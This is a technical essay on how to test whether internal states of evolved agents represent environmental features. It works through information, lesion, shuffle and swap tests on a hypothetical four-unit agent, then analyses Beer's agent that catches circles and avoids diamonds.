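# Testing for representation in evolved agents: does an internal state track a feature of the environment, and does the agent use it?

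## What is being tested, and how simple agents are evolved

An evolved agent is a simulated creature with a simple body, a few sensors and a small neural network that turns sensor readings into movement. To set the network's connections, a computer program starts with random networks, scores each one on a task such as finding food, copies the better ones with small random changes, and repeats this for many generations. Researchers have built such agents since the early 1990s to study perception, memory and decision-making in systems simple enough to analyze in detail. The agents also offer a way to test claims about representation, the idea that a state inside an organism or machine can stand for something in its surroundings. Neuroscience and cognitive science rely heavily on this idea, but researchers in both fields disagree about what evidence would show that a given state represents something.

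An agent that forages on a flat surface might have a network of a few units, each with a value that an experimenter can record and change. If one unit is highly active whenever food is to the agent's right and quiet whenever food is to its left, does that unit represent which side the food is on?

The recordings cannot settle this. A good forager turns towards food, so a unit that only follows the agent's own turning will show the same pattern, even if it affects nothing else in the network. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, illustrate the same problem with an imaginary experiment in which a person looks at apples and decides whether to eat them. If the ripe apples are red and the unripe ones green, brain activity that depends only on colour will look like a representation of ripeness. The mistake is revealed only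 when someone tests a variety that can be green when ripe. Their example also includes a brain area that receives spillover from the area that drives the decision. Its activity carries information about both ripeness and the decision but plays no part in the decision. Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2021), in *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience*, go further and say that neural activity is sure to correspond statistically to many things it does not represent.

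In a lesion test, the experimenter removes the unit by fixing its value at zero, then lets the agent forage again and compares the scores. A large drop shows that the unit matters, but not that it matters because its value matches the side of the food. The unit's average activity might instead give the motors a steady push, without which the agent barely moves. Any constant value of about the right size would then do just as well. Baker and colleagues have a similar worry about activity that is only a "causal relay", which takes part in a behaviour without representing anything in particular.

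Even together, the two findings don't establish that the unit is a representation. The unit could follow the agent's turning and also supply the push. It would then correlate with the food, and removing it would do damage, but the correlation and the damage would be unrelated. Calling the unit a representation requires evidence that the two are connected.

### Information, use and misrepresentation

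A proposal for making that connection comes from work on language models, which are large networks trained on text. Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, splits a system at some chosen point. Everything upstream of the point produces a pattern of internal activity, and everything downstream turns that activity into an output. On her account the activity represents a property of the input if it meets three criteria:

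- Information: the activity carries information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the activity could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property on a particular input.

Philosophers of cognitive science already widely endorse these conditions, and Harding does not present them as a new theory. She calls them building blocks rather than necessary and sufficient conditions, and asks what experiment would check each one.

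The usual measure for the first criterion is mutual information, which rests on entropy. The entropy of a variable $x$ is the uncertainty about it, in bits:

$$H(x) = -\sum_i p(x_i)\,\log_2 p(x_i)$$

where $p(x_i)$ is the probability of the value $x_i$. The mutual information between $x$ and $y$ is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

$$I(x;y) = H(x) - H(x \mid y)$$

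If food is on the left and right equally often, its side has an entropy of 1 bit. A unit that always matches the side carries 1 bit of information about it, while one that matches nine times in ten, whichever side the food is on, carries about 0.53 bits.

Pohl and colleagues divide the mutual information in two different ways. Dividing it by the entropy of the feature (the property of the environment at issue, here the side of the food) gives what they call sensitivity, the share of the feature's variation that the activity captures. Dividing it by the entropy of the activity gives specificity, the share of the activity's variation that the feature accounts for. A unit that reliably differs between left and right but also varies with the distance of the food would score high on sensitivity and lower on specificity. If a unit has continuous values, the experimenter usually has to sort them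 into bins first, which can bias the estimate. More importantly here, mutual information is symmetric. $I(x;y)$ equals $I(y;x)$, so it can't show what causes what.

That is why Harding's second criterion calls for an intervention. If an experimenter reduces the information that the activity carries about the property, and leaves everything else about the activity unchanged, a system that was using the information should perform worse "in an expected way". Removing only that information can be hard. A single unit in the forager might carry information about both the side of the food and its distance, and a clumsy intervention would wipe out both. Worse performance is also not enough unless it is the expected kind, which Harding illustrates with a referee's example. A language model has to continue "the man with the children" with a verb. If the intervention destroys information about singular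 and plural, the model should start to waver between "is" and "are". If it switches confidently to "was" instead, its output is worse, but the change is not evidence that the model was using singular and plural. For the forager, the expected failure is turning the wrong way about half the time, rather than stopping altogether.

A unit misrepresents the food's side when it carries information about the side in general but has the wrong value on a particular occasion. For example, it has the value that normally goes with food on the right while the food is on the left, and the agent turns right. A unit whose value bears no relation to the food fails the information criterion, so it does not represent the food at all. Harding includes misrepresentation as a criterion because researchers want to explain failures as well as successes. Her test starts from a case in which the system has failed.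 Pushing the activity towards the value that fits the true state of affairs should then improve performance.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves this third criterion out of its list for diagnosing representations, on the ground that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain anything. That may be right as a matter of definition, but misrepresentation is hard to replace as evidence. Scrambling a unit shows at most that the agent needs it. If the unit is instead given the wrong value and the agent then acts as though food were there when it isn't, that is some evidence of which feature the unit's value corresponds to.

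### The neuroscientists' criteria, and purpose

Baker, Lansdell and Kording arrived at a similar list from neuroscience. Their 2021 preprint has four criteria: the activity must correspond to the thing represented, help to cause behaviour, have its causal role exclusively, and have a purpose (the teleological criterion). The exclusivity criterion deals with cases such as two neural populations running in parallel, either of which is enough to drive the behaviour. They argue that neither is then *the* representation. *Three aspects of representation in neuroscience* (Baker, Lansdell and Kording, 2022) names only correlation, causal role and teleology. Exclusivity is no longer a separate criterion, although the causal role must still be a "characteristic" effect on behaviour. Redundancy still complicates testing, because removing either of two redundant units may do no damage, and a researcher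 who relied on single lesions would then miss both.

Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, illustrates the three aspects with a mouse. Some neurons fire whenever the mouse sees a predator (correlation), their firing makes the mouse run (causal role), and this mechanism exists so that the mouse will survive (teleology).

Correlation and causal role correspond fairly well to Harding's information and use. Teleology is an addition, but it answers a question that her misrepresentation criterion also raises, which is what standard determines whether a state is right or wrong. Harding stipulates this standard by assuming a task and a measure of how good each output is, while Baker and colleagues ask where the standard comes from. The framework of Pohl and colleagues adds invariance (the activity does not change with irrelevant features) and functionality (later processes use it)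 to sensitivity and specificity, but it has no separate dimension for purpose.

A state's causes alone do not provide a standard for whether it represents something correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of a woman who sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. If a state represents whatever causes it, then her state represents "a cat or a small fox", and she has made no mistake. Every other error would likewise count as a correct representation of something broader.

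Many philosophers fill the gap with the biological idea of function. On the most common account, an item's function is what it was selected for. Hearts pump blood and also make a rhythmic noise, but hearts exist now because past hearts helped their owners survive and reproduce by pumping. Pumping is therefore their function, and the noise is a by-product. An item can have a function and fail to perform it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a damaged pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it. By the same reasoning, a state with the function of indicating cats can be wrongly triggered by a fox. Natural selection over generations is the standard source of functions, though some versions of the account also allow learning to confer them, and a rival tradition denies that function needs a history at all.

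### How an agent evolves

Evolved agents have a selection history of just this kind, though it takes only hours or days of computing. The researcher first decides how a string of numbers, called a genome, will encode a complete network. The computer generates a first population of random genomes, builds a network from each and runs each agent in the simulated world. Most agents do nothing useful, but a few happen to drift towards food and get a slightly higher task score, called fitness. The algorithm then picks parents, favouring the fitter agents, and copies their genomes into the next generation with occasional random changes, called mutations. Some algorithms also mix the genomes of two parents.

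In *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks* (2021), for example, each population had 100 agents, and each genome began as 5,000 random bytes. The algorithm chose parents by tournament, drawing five agents at a time and letting the fittest reproduce. On a block-catching task, evolution ran for 20,000 generations, or two million agents, and the researchers repeated the whole run 250 times. Repetition matters because separate runs can produce different networks, as the title of *Evolution leads to a diversity of motion-detection neuronal circuits* (2018) indicates.

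The algorithm selects agents by their score alone. It does not examine individual units or reward them for matching the position of food. A unit that tracks food can spread because tracking raises fitness, but it can also spread by luck or because the same genome contains an unrelated improvement. So we cannot conclude that a particular unit has the function of tracking food just because the agent evolved.

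### Two kinds of network

Many of these agents run on a continuous-time recurrent neural network, in which units change smoothly over time and feed back on one another. *Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics of Associative Memory Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) describes the type as a widely used model of neural activity in artificial agents. Each unit $i$ obeys the equation

$$\tau_i \frac{dy_i}{dt} = -y_i + \sum_{j=1}^{N} w_{ji}\,\sigma(y_j + \theta_j) + I_i, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

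Here $y_i$ is the unit's state, roughly comparable to the electrical potential of a nerve cell, and $dy_i/dt$ is the rate at which it changes. A unit with a larger time constant $\tau_i$ responds more slowly. The term $-y_i$ is a leak that draws the state back towards zero when nothing else acts on it. The sum is the total influence of all $N$ units on unit $i$, including its own. The weight $w_{ji}$ is the strength of the connection from unit $j$ to unit $i$, positive if it excites and negative if it inhibits. The bias $\theta_j$ makes unit $j$ easier or harder to activate. The function $\sigma$ converts unit $j$'s state and bias into a value between 0 and 1, which modellers interpret as a firing rate. The term $I_i$ is the input from the sensors.

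Evolution sets the connection strengths, biases and time constants. *The Dynamically Extended Mind* (2013) began its artificial selection with three fully connected units. Such a network has nine connection strengths (including each unit's connection to itself), three biases and three time constants, plus the strengths of the connections from the sensors. *Information theoretic analysis of computational models* (2021) calls these networks perhaps the simplest nonlinear, continuous model of their kind, and universal approximators of dynamics. They can also have memory, because a unit with a strong enough positive connection to itself can stay high after the input that raised it has gone. Its value may then depend as much on what the agent met earlier as on what its sensors register now.

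A Markov brain consists of binary units (0 or 1) joined by small logic gates, and it updates in discrete steps. At each step, every gate reads the current values of a few units, looks up the result in its own table and writes it to one or more units for the next step. In *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?* (2019), each gate has two inputs and one output, so only 16 different tables are possible. *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks* allows two to four inputs and two to four outputs per gate, and when several gates write to the same unit, the unit becomes 1 if any of them outputs a 1. The next state depends only on the present one, but a gate can preserve a unit's value by writing it back at each step.

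The genome of a Markov brain is a string of bytes that works somewhat like DNA. A program scans it for a particular pair of bytes, the start codon, and reads the stretch that follows as the description of one gate: how many inputs and outputs it has, which units they connect to and what its table contains. A mutation can therefore create, disable or rewire a gate. Markov brains have no fixed layers, and according to *Markov Brains* (2017), their key difference from conventional networks is that their components need not all perform the same function. *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (2012) measured R in both Markov brains and a more conventional network. R is the information that internal states carry about the environment beyond what the current sensor values carry.

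### Why evolved agents suit the question

An experimenter can record every unit of such an agent at every moment, without noise. Baker and colleagues say that showing that one circuit in a brain has a distinctive causal role requires a comprehensive view of the nervous system, and recording at that level is feasible only in a few small animals, such as zebrafish larvae. In many organisms, it also remains difficult to intervene on the right neurons without affecting others. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that in artificial networks observations are exact, experiments are perfectly reproducible and a researcher can intervene at any point. They are writing about trained networks, but the same holds for evolved ones. An experimenter can give an agent the same food in the same place a thousand times, with one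 unit altered and everything else identical.

They also warn that complete knowledge of a network's parts does not amount to understanding it, which applies here too. Their networks remain puzzling even though every number in them can be inspected. Smaller networks are easier to understand. In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, Beer built an agent that catches circles and avoids diamonds. He wanted a concrete example for checking arguments about bodies, environments and dynamics in cognitive science, which often lacked one.

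The other advantage of evolving agents on a computer is that the computer can save every genome along with its parent and its score. A researcher can then follow the line of descent, the chain of ancestors from the first random agent to the final one, find the generation in which a unit began to track food, and check whether fitness rose at the same time. For many neural processes in animals, the relevant evolutionary data may not be available, which is one reason Baker and colleagues say their teleological criterion is so hard to establish.

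Nobody designs a representation into an evolved agent. Any internal state that tracks a feature of the environment arose because networks that had it left more copies, or by accident. By contrast, an engineer who writes a program with a variable named "food position" discovers nothing by finding that variable later. A researcher who evolves agents still makes choices that shape the outcome, including the sensors, the task, the rule for awarding fitness and often the number of units. Rewarding agents for reaching food makes the food's position matter to their success, but there may be no unit that tracks it, since an agent can sometimes reach food by reacting to its sensors from moment to moment.

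## The test step by step on a four-unit agent

This example uses a hypothetical agent with four internal units, and round numbers to keep the arithmetic short. In each trial, food is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a cue at the start shows which side. The cue then disappears, and the agent has to move to one side without any sensory information about where the food is. Its fitness, $F$, is the share of trials in which it reaches the food.

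- Unit A stores the cue. The value 1 goes with food on the right and 0 with food on the left, and A has the correct value in 90% of trials, whichever side the food is on. The agent moves right when A is 1 and left when A is 0.
- Unit B copies A but has no effect on anything else.
- Unit C is always 1. If it were 0, the agent could not move.
- Unit D equals 1 + A, so it is either 1 or 2. The motors need D to be above zero, but beyond that its value makes no difference to them.

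The agent reaches the food whenever A is correct, so $F = 0.9$. The description makes clear that A is the only unit that matters because of what it tracks. An experimenter without the description has to work this out from measurements.

### Which units track the food

The side of the food, $S$, has an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing A's value leaves a 10% chance that the food is on the other side, and the remaining uncertainty is

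$$H(S \mid A) = -0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469$$

The mutual information between A and the food's side is therefore $1 - 0.469 = 0.531$ bits. B always equals A, so it also carries 0.531 bits. D carries the same amount because its value, 1 or 2, determines A. C never changes, so it carries no information.

This measurement can't distinguish A from B, which does nothing. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, make the same point with a small hand-written network that takes three numbers, $i$, $j$ and $k$, and outputs their sum. One internal unit holds $i + j$, another $k$ and a third the full sum, but the output depends only on the third. Researchers often look for information in a network with a probe, a separate model trained to predict some property from the network's internal activity. A probe would recover $i + j$ perfectly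 from the first unit, although changing that unit would never change the output.

They found a similar gap in BERT, a language model, after training it to judge how two sentences relate logically. Probes detected information about the relation between the sentences' object phrases in nearly every part of the network the researchers examined, but interventions showed that only a few of those parts used it.

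### What a lesion adds

In a lesion test the experimenter holds a unit $u$ at zero and measures the drop in fitness:

$$\text{lesion loss} = F - F[u \leftarrow 0]$$

With A held at zero, the agent goes left in every trial. It finds all the food on the left and none on the right, so its fitness drops by 0.4, from 0.9 to 0.5. Holding B at zero doesn't change its fitness. With C or D at zero, the agent doesn't move, and its fitness drops to 0.

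The lesion rules out B, but it makes D look better than A. D carries exactly as much information about the food as A, and removing D does more than twice as much damage. An experimenter who ranked the units on these two measurements would wrongly pick D as the best candidate for a representation of the food's side.

The agent stops instead of guessing a side, which hints at the mistake. The hint may be much fainter in a real agent. An agent without enough drive to its motors might still drift about and miss the food in much the same way as one that was guessing.

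The problem with D arises from setting it to zero, a value it never has in normal operation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of language models, notes that zero is the simplest replacement but is typically outside what a network normally encounters. Replacing D with its average, 1.5, would avoid the problem because the motors would still run. Using the average would cause a new problem for A, however, because A is never at its average of 0.5, and the agent's design doesn't determine which way the agent would go at that value. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the replacement value among several choices that affect the outcome of such experiments and that researchers often leave implicit.

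### The shuffle test and the adaptive contribution

The shuffle test keeps a unit's usual values and breaks only their connection with the current trial. The experimenter takes the unit's value from a randomly chosen other trial and writes it in:

$$\text{shuffle loss} = F - F[u \leftarrow u'], \qquad u' \sim p(u)$$

Here $p(u)$ is the distribution of values the unit normally takes, and $u'$ is independent of where the food is now. When A is shuffled, it matches the food's side half the time, so fitness falls to 0.5, a loss of 0.4. When D is shuffled, it is still 1 or 2, so the motors still run and fitness doesn't fall. Shuffling C leaves it at 1, and B has no effect on behaviour.

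The shuffle loss measures the unit's adaptive contribution, the part of its effect on fitness that depends on its value matching the feature. Adding and subtracting the shuffled fitness splits the lesion loss in two:

$$F - F[u \leftarrow 0] = \big(F - F[u \leftarrow u']\big) + \big(F[u \leftarrow u'] - F[u \leftarrow 0]\big)$$

The first bracket is the adaptive contribution. The second is what the unit contributes just by having its usual values instead of zero. For unit A, the first bracket is 0.4 and the second is 0. For unit D, the first is 0 and the second is 0.9.

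*Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) proposes measuring information by what an agent loses when that information is scrambled. The aim is to separate correlations that matter to a system from those that don't. The method replaces the joint distribution of system and environment, $p(x,y)$, with the product $p(x)\,p(y)$, which keeps each distribution the same but removes the correlation between them. Kolchinsky and Wolpert let both versions run and compare how well the system maintains itself, which they call its viability. For example, rocks last just as long if someone moves them to another field, but a bird that remembers where it hid food will probably starve if someone moves it to a random forest.

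The shuffle test applies their method to a single unit and replaces viability with fitness. They measure viability by how well a system keeps its own states from spreading out, because they want a standard that does not depend on an assigned goal. They might object to fitness, since a researcher wrote the scoring rule. But evolution selected the agent by that score, so it is the natural standard for asking what a unit contributed to the agent's selection.

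An adaptive contribution can be negative. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention a mutant bacterium that senses the direction of food and swims away from it. Reversing the four-unit agent's motor connections would send it to the wrong side in 90% of trials. Shuffling A would then raise the agent's fitness from 0.1 to 0.5, so A's contribution would be −0.4. A would still track the food and control the agent's movement, but this would lower the agent's fitness.

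Scrambling can also be partial. In *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023) simulated a forager that moves in a straight line until it detects food nearby and then turns towards it. The forager was designed, not evolved, and they scrambled its sensor instead of an internal unit. A noise setting $\eta$ between 0 and 1 determined how far the new heading could stray from the food's true direction, with $\eta = 1$ making it completely random. On their measure, each detection supplies $\log_2(1/\eta)$ bits, which is 2 bits at $\eta = 1/4$ and none at $\eta = 1$. They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 noise levels. Up to a critical level, the forager lived about as long as it did with a perfect sensor. Beyond that level, its expected lifetime fell sharply. The perfect sensor therefore gave more precise information about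 the food's direction than the forager needed, which a full scramble alone would not have revealed.

### The swap test

A shuffle breaks every connection between a unit and the current trial, including those unrelated to the feature under test. If a unit tracks the food's distance as well as its side, we can't tell from the drop in fitness which of the two the agent needed. Kolchinsky and Wolpert describe a system that has 1,001 bits of information about its environment, but only 1 bit, the location of food, affects its survival. Their remedy is a partial scramble that preserves that bit and destroys the rest.

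For a single unit, the experimenter can do this by swapping values only between trials with food on the same side. If only the side matters, fitness should not change, and for A it stays at 0.9. Causal scrubbing, a method for testing explanations of language models, relies on the same prediction. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives the example of a node that supposedly detects whether a number is even. Replacing the node's activity with its activity for a different even number should leave the output unchanged.

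The swap test makes the opposite exchange. The experimenter runs the trial a second time with the cue on the other side and everything else identical, including the random noise that makes A fail in some trials. The unit's value from the second run then goes into the first:

$$\text{swap loss} = F - F[u \leftarrow u_{\bar{s}}]$$

where $u_{\bar{s}}$ is the value that the unit would have had with the food on the other side. For A this turns every 1 into a 0 and every 0 into a 1. The agent now finds the food only in the 10% of trials in which A would otherwise have been wrong, so fitness drops to 0.1 and the loss is 0.8. That is twice the shuffle loss because half of all shuffled values come from trials with the food on the same side and do no harm. D goes from 1 to 2 or from 2 to 1, and the motors run as before. C would have been 1 in either case.

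| Unit | Information about the food's side | Fitness lost in lesion | Fitness lost in shuffle | Fitness lost in swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.531 bits | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |
| B | 0.531 bits | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |
| C | 0 bits | 0.9 − 0 = 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |
| D | 0.531 bits | 0.9 − 0 = 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |

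D passes a correlation test and a lesion test, but its effect on behaviour does not depend on what it tracks. Of the four measurements, only the shuffle and the swap distinguish D from A.

The experimenter should record where the agent goes after a swap, as well as how much fitness it loses. After a swap of A, the agent goes to the side opposite the food in 90% of trials, as often as it would if the food were there. Jamming the motors would reduce fitness by 0.9, more than the swap does, but the agent would then reach neither side. The swap counts in favour of A because the agent's behaviour changes to suit the other position of the food.

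The swap test is a version of the interchange intervention, which Geiger and some of his co-authors introduced in 2020. Geiger and colleagues explain it with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first adds the first two, $x$ and $y$, and stores the sum at a certain location. Given 1, 2 and 3, the network outputs 6. The experimenter runs it on 4, 5 and 6, copies the activity at that location, and puts the copy into the run on 1, 2 and 3. If the location holds $x + y$, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The hypothesis passes if such predictions hold for every pair of inputs.

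The language experiments singled out the pairs for which the hypothesis predicts a changed output. The other pairs are much weaker evidence, because a unit with no influence on the output would pass them. For the same reason, a swap between trials with food on the same side is useful only alongside a swap between trials with food on opposite sides, because B would pass the same-side swap.

Much of the later literature uses the term activation patching. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe it as overwriting activity during one run with activity saved from a run on a different input. They list interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation among its other names.

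### When unit A is wrong

A has the wrong value in about 100 of 1,000 trials. Each time, the agent follows it to the side without food, so these are cases of misrepresentation.

The experimenter can't tell from the agent's errors alone which unit is responsible, because A, B and D are all wrong in the same 100 trials. B is a copy of A, and D is 1 where it should be 2 or the reverse. Harding's test for misrepresentation distinguishes the units by correcting each one and looking for an improvement. If the experimenter gives A the right value in those 100 trials, the agent finds the food every time and its overall fitness rises from 0.9 to 1. Correcting B or D leaves the agent on the wrong side.

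In a swap, the experimenter forces a value on the agent, which may create a combination of unit values that never occurs naturally. The 100 errors add to the swap test's evidence because they happened without interference, and in every one the agent went where we would expect from A's value.

### Two complications in real agents

The invented agent is easier to test than real agents usually are, because the side of the food varies independently of everything else in its world and its sensors register nothing once the cue has gone.

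*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) shows that when two features vary together in training, an agent can seem to follow one while actually following the other. The researchers trained an agent in a T-shaped maze with a reward at the end of one arm. During training, a sand floor always went with a reward on the left and a grass floor with a reward on the right. The agent reached the reward about 99% of the time. The researchers then left the floor as it was and decided at random in each trial whether to move the reward to the other arm. The agent's success fell to around 50%, because it had been following the floor. Another agent, trained on all four combinations of floor and reward, still went to the reward more than 99% of the time.

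The same question would arise for an internal unit in the first maze. A unit that tracked the floor would track the reward's side equally well, and a swap between the two training conditions would change both features at once. The experimenter needs trials in which the floor and the reward's side vary independently. Harding allows that when an experiment cannot separate two properties, it may be "genuinely indeterminate" which of them a system represents.

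The sensors cause trouble when the experimenter wants to show that a unit stores something. Imagine that the four-unit agent drifts towards one wall after seeing the cue, and that a sensor detects which wall is near. A unit that merely repeats the sensor's current reading would carry information about the food, with no memory involved. The usual correction is to measure the information that the unit adds to the current sensor values $X$:

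$$I(u;S \mid X) = H(S \mid X) - H(S \mid u, X)$$

This is 0 for a unit that only repeats the sensor. In the original example, where the sensors are blank after the cue, A keeps its full 0.531 bits. But if A steers the drift, the sensor reading soon matches A perfectly, and A's corrected information falls to 0 even though A is storing the cue.

Another experiment by Déletang and colleagues shows how to settle such a case. A patch of grass or sand at the start of a corridor indicated which arm held the reward, and the agent could see only one tile around itself. An agent with an internal memory and one without both chose the correct arm at least 97% of the time. Near the end of the corridor, the researchers then pushed each agent to the opposite wall. The agent with a memory still found the reward more than 99% of the time. The agent without one succeeded about 11% of the time after a grass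 cue and less than 1% after a sand cue, because it had been using its position to store the cue, walking along the wall on the correct side.

### The general procedure

For a real agent, the test has seven steps, and each one removes a particular kind of false positive.

1. Choose the feature, and list any others that vary with it, before looking at the recordings. This guards against coincidences. Someone who compares 4 units with 50 features makes 200 comparisons, and at a threshold of one false alarm in twenty, about 10 will look significant even if no unit tracks anything.
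2. Measure the mutual information between the unit and the feature. This removes units such as C, which the agent needs but which carry no information.
3. Measure it again with the current sensor values taken into account, and intervene on the agent's position if necessary. This removes units that appear to remember something but only relay what the sensors register now.
4. Lesion the unit. This removes units such as B, which carry information that nothing uses.
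5. Shuffle the unit's values between trials. This removes units such as D, which matter only because their values stay within a certain range.
6. Swap in the value for a different state of the feature, and check that behaviour changes to suit it. Exchanging values between trials with the same state serves as a control. This removes units that the agent needs to match something other than the chosen feature.
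7. Examine the agent's natural errors, and correct the unit in those trials. This removes units that can steer the agent when an experimenter forces a value on them but do not steer it otherwise.

Failing a step is not always conclusive, since single lesions can miss redundant units.

A positive result also holds only for a particular task. *Representation in large language models* objects to Harding's criteria, arguing that including the task in the definition makes claims about representation less general. For evolved agents the restriction is hard to avoid, because the adaptive contribution depends on the environment as well as the network. Suppose the food were on the right in 90% of trials instead of 50%. A would still be correct 90% of the time, and swapping it would still lower the score by 0.8, so it would control the agent's direction as strongly as before. But shuffling A would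 now lower the score by only about 0.14, because most of the shuffled values would be 1, which sends the agent right, where the food would usually be. An agent with A fixed at 1 would always go right and score 0.9, the same as the intact agent.

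## Beer's agent that catches circles and avoids diamonds, and Mirolli's re-analysis

Randall Beer's 2003 agent has 14 units, none designed for a particular job. He evolved the agent to catch circles and avoid diamonds, worked out in detail how it tells them apart, and concluded that calling its internal states representations would add nothing to the explanation. Much of the later argument about representation in evolved agents responds to this conclusion.

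### The agent and its task

The agent is a disc 30 units across that slides left and right along the floor while objects fall towards it. Seven rays fan out upwards from its body over an angle of 30 degrees. When an object crosses a ray, that ray's sensor receives an input, which is stronger the closer the object is. Two motors push in opposite directions, and the difference between their outputs sets the agent's speed. Each trial has one object, either a circle 30 units across or a diamond with sides 30 units long. The object starts up to 50 units to the left or right of the agent and falls straight down at constant speed.

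The controller is a continuous-time recurrent neural network with three layers. Seven sensory units, one for each ray, feed five interneurons. Each interneuron feeds the two motor units and all five interneurons, including itself. Beer required the left and right halves of the network to be mirror images.

Fitness is the average score over 24 trials:

$$F = \frac{1}{24}\sum_{i=1}^{24} p_i, \qquad p_i = \begin{cases} 1 - |d_i| & \text{for a circle} \\ |d_i| & \text{for a diamond} \end{cases}$$

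Here $d_i$ is the horizontal distance between the agent and the object when the object reaches the agent's height, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Beer ran the evolution 14 times with small variations, and seven runs produced agents that scored above 90%. He analyzed the best one, which scored 99.83% on the 24 trials after 80 generations and 97.08% on 10,000 trials with random starting positions. Some of its errors were unavoidable. A diamond directly overhead gives the two halves of the network identical inputs, so the agent cannot move to either side and catches the diamond.

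### How the agent tells the shapes apart

The agent first moves underneath the object, whatever its shape, and then sweeps back and forth below it. Under a circle, the sweeps shrink until the agent is centred. Under a diamond, the agent starts to turn back for the second time, pauses, and then moves further away. Beer thinks the sweeping probably amplifies the difference between the shapes, which produce almost the same readings on the agent's seven coarse rays early in the object's fall.

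Beer altered the objects to find out which feature the agent was using. The circle fits exactly inside the diamond, so the two differ only at the diamond's four corners, and the agent can't see the top one. He tried all eight combinations of the other three. A corner on either side was enough to make the agent avoid the object, while the bottom corner made very little difference. This suggested that the agent was responding to width. He then varied the width of lines, wedges, ellipses, diamonds and circle–diamond hybrids from 30 units to 42.4, the diamond's width from corner to corner. The agent changed from catching to avoiding at a width of about 33 for all of them. An experimenter who had searched the network for a unit that tracks pointed corners, without first running these tests, would have been looking for the wrong feature.

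Oddly, the agent caught many objects about 40 units wide, although it avoided slightly narrower and slightly wider ones. It had never encountered such objects during its evolution.

To find out when the agent commits to catching or avoiding, Beer next replaced the circle with a diamond, or the reverse, partway through the fall. If the agent had already committed, the switch should make no difference. He found no single moment of commitment. Switching from a circle to a diamond still changed the outcome while the agent was first moving under the circle. A switch during the first sweep mostly didn't, but a switch during later sweeps did, except around the points where the agent turned back. With diamonds, the agent was fairly, but not completely, committed by the time it paused. Beer concludes that the agent makes and unmakes its "decision" repeatedly, and that a stable decision exists only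 when the movement expressing it is nearly complete.

Beer changed the object and let the network react, so this experiment differs from the swap test. The results show when the object's shape still affects the outcome, but not which internal state, if any, carries information about the shape.

### The coupled dynamics

Beer explains the behaviour by treating the network, the body and the falling object as one system. Its 16 variables are the states of the 14 units and the object's horizontal and vertical position relative to the agent. He plotted how these variables change together over many trials. The paths form two bundles, one for objects that start on the left and one for objects that start on the right, and the bundles cross each time the agent sweeps under the object. With a circle, they meet at what would have been their fourth crossing and stay on the midline, so the agent catches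 it. With wider objects, the crossings happen earlier and the bundles miss each other.

This explains the oddity, because at widths of about 40 the bundles meet at the third crossing instead. It also implies that the agent should catch some objects wider than the diamond, when the bundles meet at the second crossing and then at the first. Beer tested diamonds up to 100 units wide and found that the agent caught them in both ranges, one from about 48 to 54 and another that began at about 59. These objects were far outside the range the agent had evolved with, so the successful predictions are good evidence that Beer understood how it works.

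To explain the bundles, Beer calculated the steady speed the agent would reach if an object stayed fixed at each point in its field of view. At some points the agent would move towards the object, at others it would move away, and in a central area it would stop. The areas where it would move away are larger for a diamond because a diamond is wider. In a real trial the agent never has time to reach a steady speed. Its units lag behind their inputs, which carries it past the object and produces the sweeps. When he shortened the interneurons' time constants to reduce this lag, the agent became much worse at telling the shapes apart.

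The same calculation shows that the agent's response depends on the object's height. If an object stays 75 units above the agent, the agent centres itself under a circle and avoids a diamond. At 50 units it does the reverse. This doesn't matter in normal trials, because by the time the object has fallen that far, the agent is already under the circle or well away from the diamond. But it supports Beer's claim that the network alone does not "know" the difference between the shapes. The correct response also depends on the object having fallen and the agent having moved as they do in a normal trial.

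Finally, he looked at individual units. Removing interneuron 10, which is nearly always off, reduced the score on circles from 95.08% to 88.77% and hardly affected the score on diamonds. Interneuron 9 drives the sweeps in one direction. On the last sweep under a circle, interneuron 12 becomes active and shuts interneuron 9 off early, which lets the agent stop. Beer predicted that if he cut the connection from 12 to 9 at that moment, the agent would overshoot. It did, and went on to avoid the circle much as it normally avoids a diamond.

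A lesion timed this precisely is much more informative than removing a unit for the whole trial, and the agent failed in the predicted way. But the result shows only that the agent needs the connection in order to stop. Beer doesn't report how much information interneuron 12, or any other, carries about width, and he doesn't perform a swap test on any unit.

### Beer's case against representation

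Beer takes the word "representation" literally, to mean something that presents a thing again, as a sketch presents a scene to someone who never saw it. An internal representation would have to stand in for something outside the agent, have a coherent meaning, and play a direct causal role.

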